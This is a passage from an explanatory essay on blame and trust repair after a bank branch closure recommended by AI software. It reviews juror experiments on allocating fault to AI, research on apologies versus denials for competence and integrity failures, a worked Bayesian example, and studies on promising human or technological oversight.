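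An AI system cannot pay compensation or resign, so blame that people place on it may end up elsewhere. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, 36% of jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had started with identical answers about a leaked manuscript:

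| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The last juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror moved all of the AI's fault to the company. Another divided it in proportion to the original shares. The last reduced the company's share and blamed the victim and the user much more. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, jurors moved some of its fault to the victim or the user. In 27%, they gave one or both more than a proportional share.

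These were legal judgements about accidents, not opinions about a company's strategy. If something similar happens after a closure, some of the blame could fall on the regional manager who ran the software, or on customers who "should have learned to use the app". This fits the earlier concern that the employee closest to a system may take the blame in place of those who designed the process. Outsiders, however, see the manager as part of the bank, so blaming the manager may still damage trust in the whole company.

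### Failures of ability and failures of integrity

Once people blame a company, their trust depends on what they think went wrong. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains why dishonesty is harder to overcome than incompetence. People assume that competent managers sometimes perform badly, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence. But they assume that only dishonest people behave dishonestly, so one lie is strong evidence of dishonesty. Honest behaviour afterwards proves little, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them.

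An invented calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the town starts out 80% confident that the bank's managers are competent and 80% confident that they are honest. It believes that competent managers fail in 20% of major decisions and incompetent ones in 40%, and that honest managers mislead the public in 1% of decisions and dishonest ones in 20%. By Bayes' rule, one failure lowers confidence in their competence to

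(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 67%

whereas one deception lowers confidence in their honesty to

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 17%

Three successful decisions would restore confidence in the managers' competence to at least 80%, but it would take 15 honest decisions to restore confidence in their honesty to that level. A company that makes one or two strategic decisions a year might need a decade to make that many.

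Kim and colleagues tested how an accused person can best respond. They showed 200 students a filmed interview with an accountant who had allegedly filed an incorrect tax return in a previous job. In one version, the accountant had not known the tax rules well enough, and in another, the error was deliberate. The accountant either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

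An apology generally worked better than a denial when the accountant was accused of lacking knowledge, while a denial worked better against a charge of dishonesty. This pattern appeared in students' ratings of the accountant's honesty, whether they would hire the accountant and how much responsibility they would give, but not in their ratings of competence or in a general measure of willingness to take risks. An accountant who apologises promises to improve but also confirms guilt, and guilt matters more when the charge is dishonesty.

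In a second study, which added evidence of guilt or innocence, people who turned out to be guilty did better if they had apologised, so the finding does not mean that guilty companies should deny everything. The students also had no history with the accountant, and employees who have known their managers for 20 years may interpret the same apology very differently.

### When nobody checked

Stakeholders who learn that nobody checked the AI's advice can see the directors as incompetent or indifferent without thinking them dishonest. They will probably see a failure of integrity as well as ability if the bank had promised a review or falsely claimed afterwards that one had taken place, or if the directors hid a warning about the visitor numbers.

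People may also see neglect itself as a breach of principle if they think anyone who closes a branch has a duty to read the papers first. On this view, a director's signature is an implicit promise that somebody has examined the decision.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the accountant either lacked knowledge or acted deliberately, so the results don't cover someone who signed without looking. The experiments on algorithms don't cover managers who ignored warnings either. It is reasonable to expect a broken promise to check to damage trust more than neglect alone, but without a direct test the size of the difference is a guess. To test this, researchers could describe the same harmful closure to several groups and vary only whether the directors had checked, failed to check, broken a promise to check or ignored a warning. They could then measure perceived ability, benevolence and integrity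 separately.

### What a company can do afterwards

An apology is the obvious response if the bank made an honest mistake. Fuoli et al. note that crisis communication researchers have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image, although experiments on trust between individuals support it only for failures of competence. Details may help, since Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite research in which people considered apologies more sincere when they mentioned changes in procedure. The bank could admit that no director had asked about branch A's opening hours and explain who will ask such questions next time. Such an apology is riskier if the bank had promised a review, because it would also confirm a broken promise.

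People are sometimes more lenient towards an algorithm, which may make blaming the system attractive. In Bigman and colleagues' final study, participants were less willing to hold the company legally liable for intentional discrimination when an algorithm was responsible (49 out of 100 compared with 67). But that legal test required prejudice, which people were reluctant to attribute to software. Residents of a town that has lost its branch are more likely to ask why nobody stopped the software, and answering "the AI did it" comes close to admitting that nobody tried. Blaming the system can also be unfair, because it may shift blame to a junior employee or a victim.

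The most direct test went against adding human review, the response that best fits the common claim. Srinivasan and Abi told 368 people about a recall of Fiat Chrysler cars with a dangerous fault in their cruise control. Some were told that an algorithm had caused the fault and others that employees had, and the company promised more supervision by either managers or technology. After an algorithm's error, attitudes to the brand averaged 4.13 when the company promised human supervision and 4.71 when it promised technological supervision. After an error by employees, the order reversed, with averages of 4.63 for human supervision and 4.15 for technological.

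In *Sorry, Siri* (Brooks), Srinivasan advises companies to publicise technological supervision but suggests it may be wiser not to publicise human supervision. This would be poor advice for a closure if people prefer a remedy that matches the cause. A software fault in a car seems to call for better software, but if directors approved a closure without reading the papers, better human review may seem the natural remedy. Every group in the experiment also received a promise, so it can't establish whether promising human supervision lowered opinions of the brand or improved them less. Keeping the review secret would also prevent stakeholders from checking whether it took place.

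Less evidence exists on whether compensation, independent inquiries or withdrawing the system restores trust after AI causes harm. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six ways of regaining customers' trust after failures of competence and integrity, and found apology and denial the most effective. It did not cover AI, and customers who can switch suppliers are in a different position from workers who have lost their jobs.

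Compensation can repair some of the harm without changing what people believe about the managers. A customer who now needs a taxi to reach the bank may accept money for the fare and still think the directors don't care. The payment is better evidence that they care if the bank offers it before a court or a newspaper forces it to, since an indifferent company would be less likely to do that.

An independent inquiry addresses people's beliefs more directly. If the bank examined the closure properly, an outsider who has seen the records can confirm this more credibly than the bank can. If it did not, the inquiry will reveal that and show any earlier denial to be false. Executives who know the examination was inadequate therefore have a reason to resist an inquiry, and stakeholders may treat a refusal as evidence of guilt.

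Withdrawing the software prevents it from repeating a mistake, but this helps only if the software was at fault. If the directors chose to give profit a weight of 0.80, they can use the same weight in a spreadsheet. Withdrawal also doesn't reopen the branch. A carmaker can repair a faulty cruise control and return the car, but a bank that has sold the building and dismissed the staff may only be able to offer the town a cash machine or a van that visits once a week.
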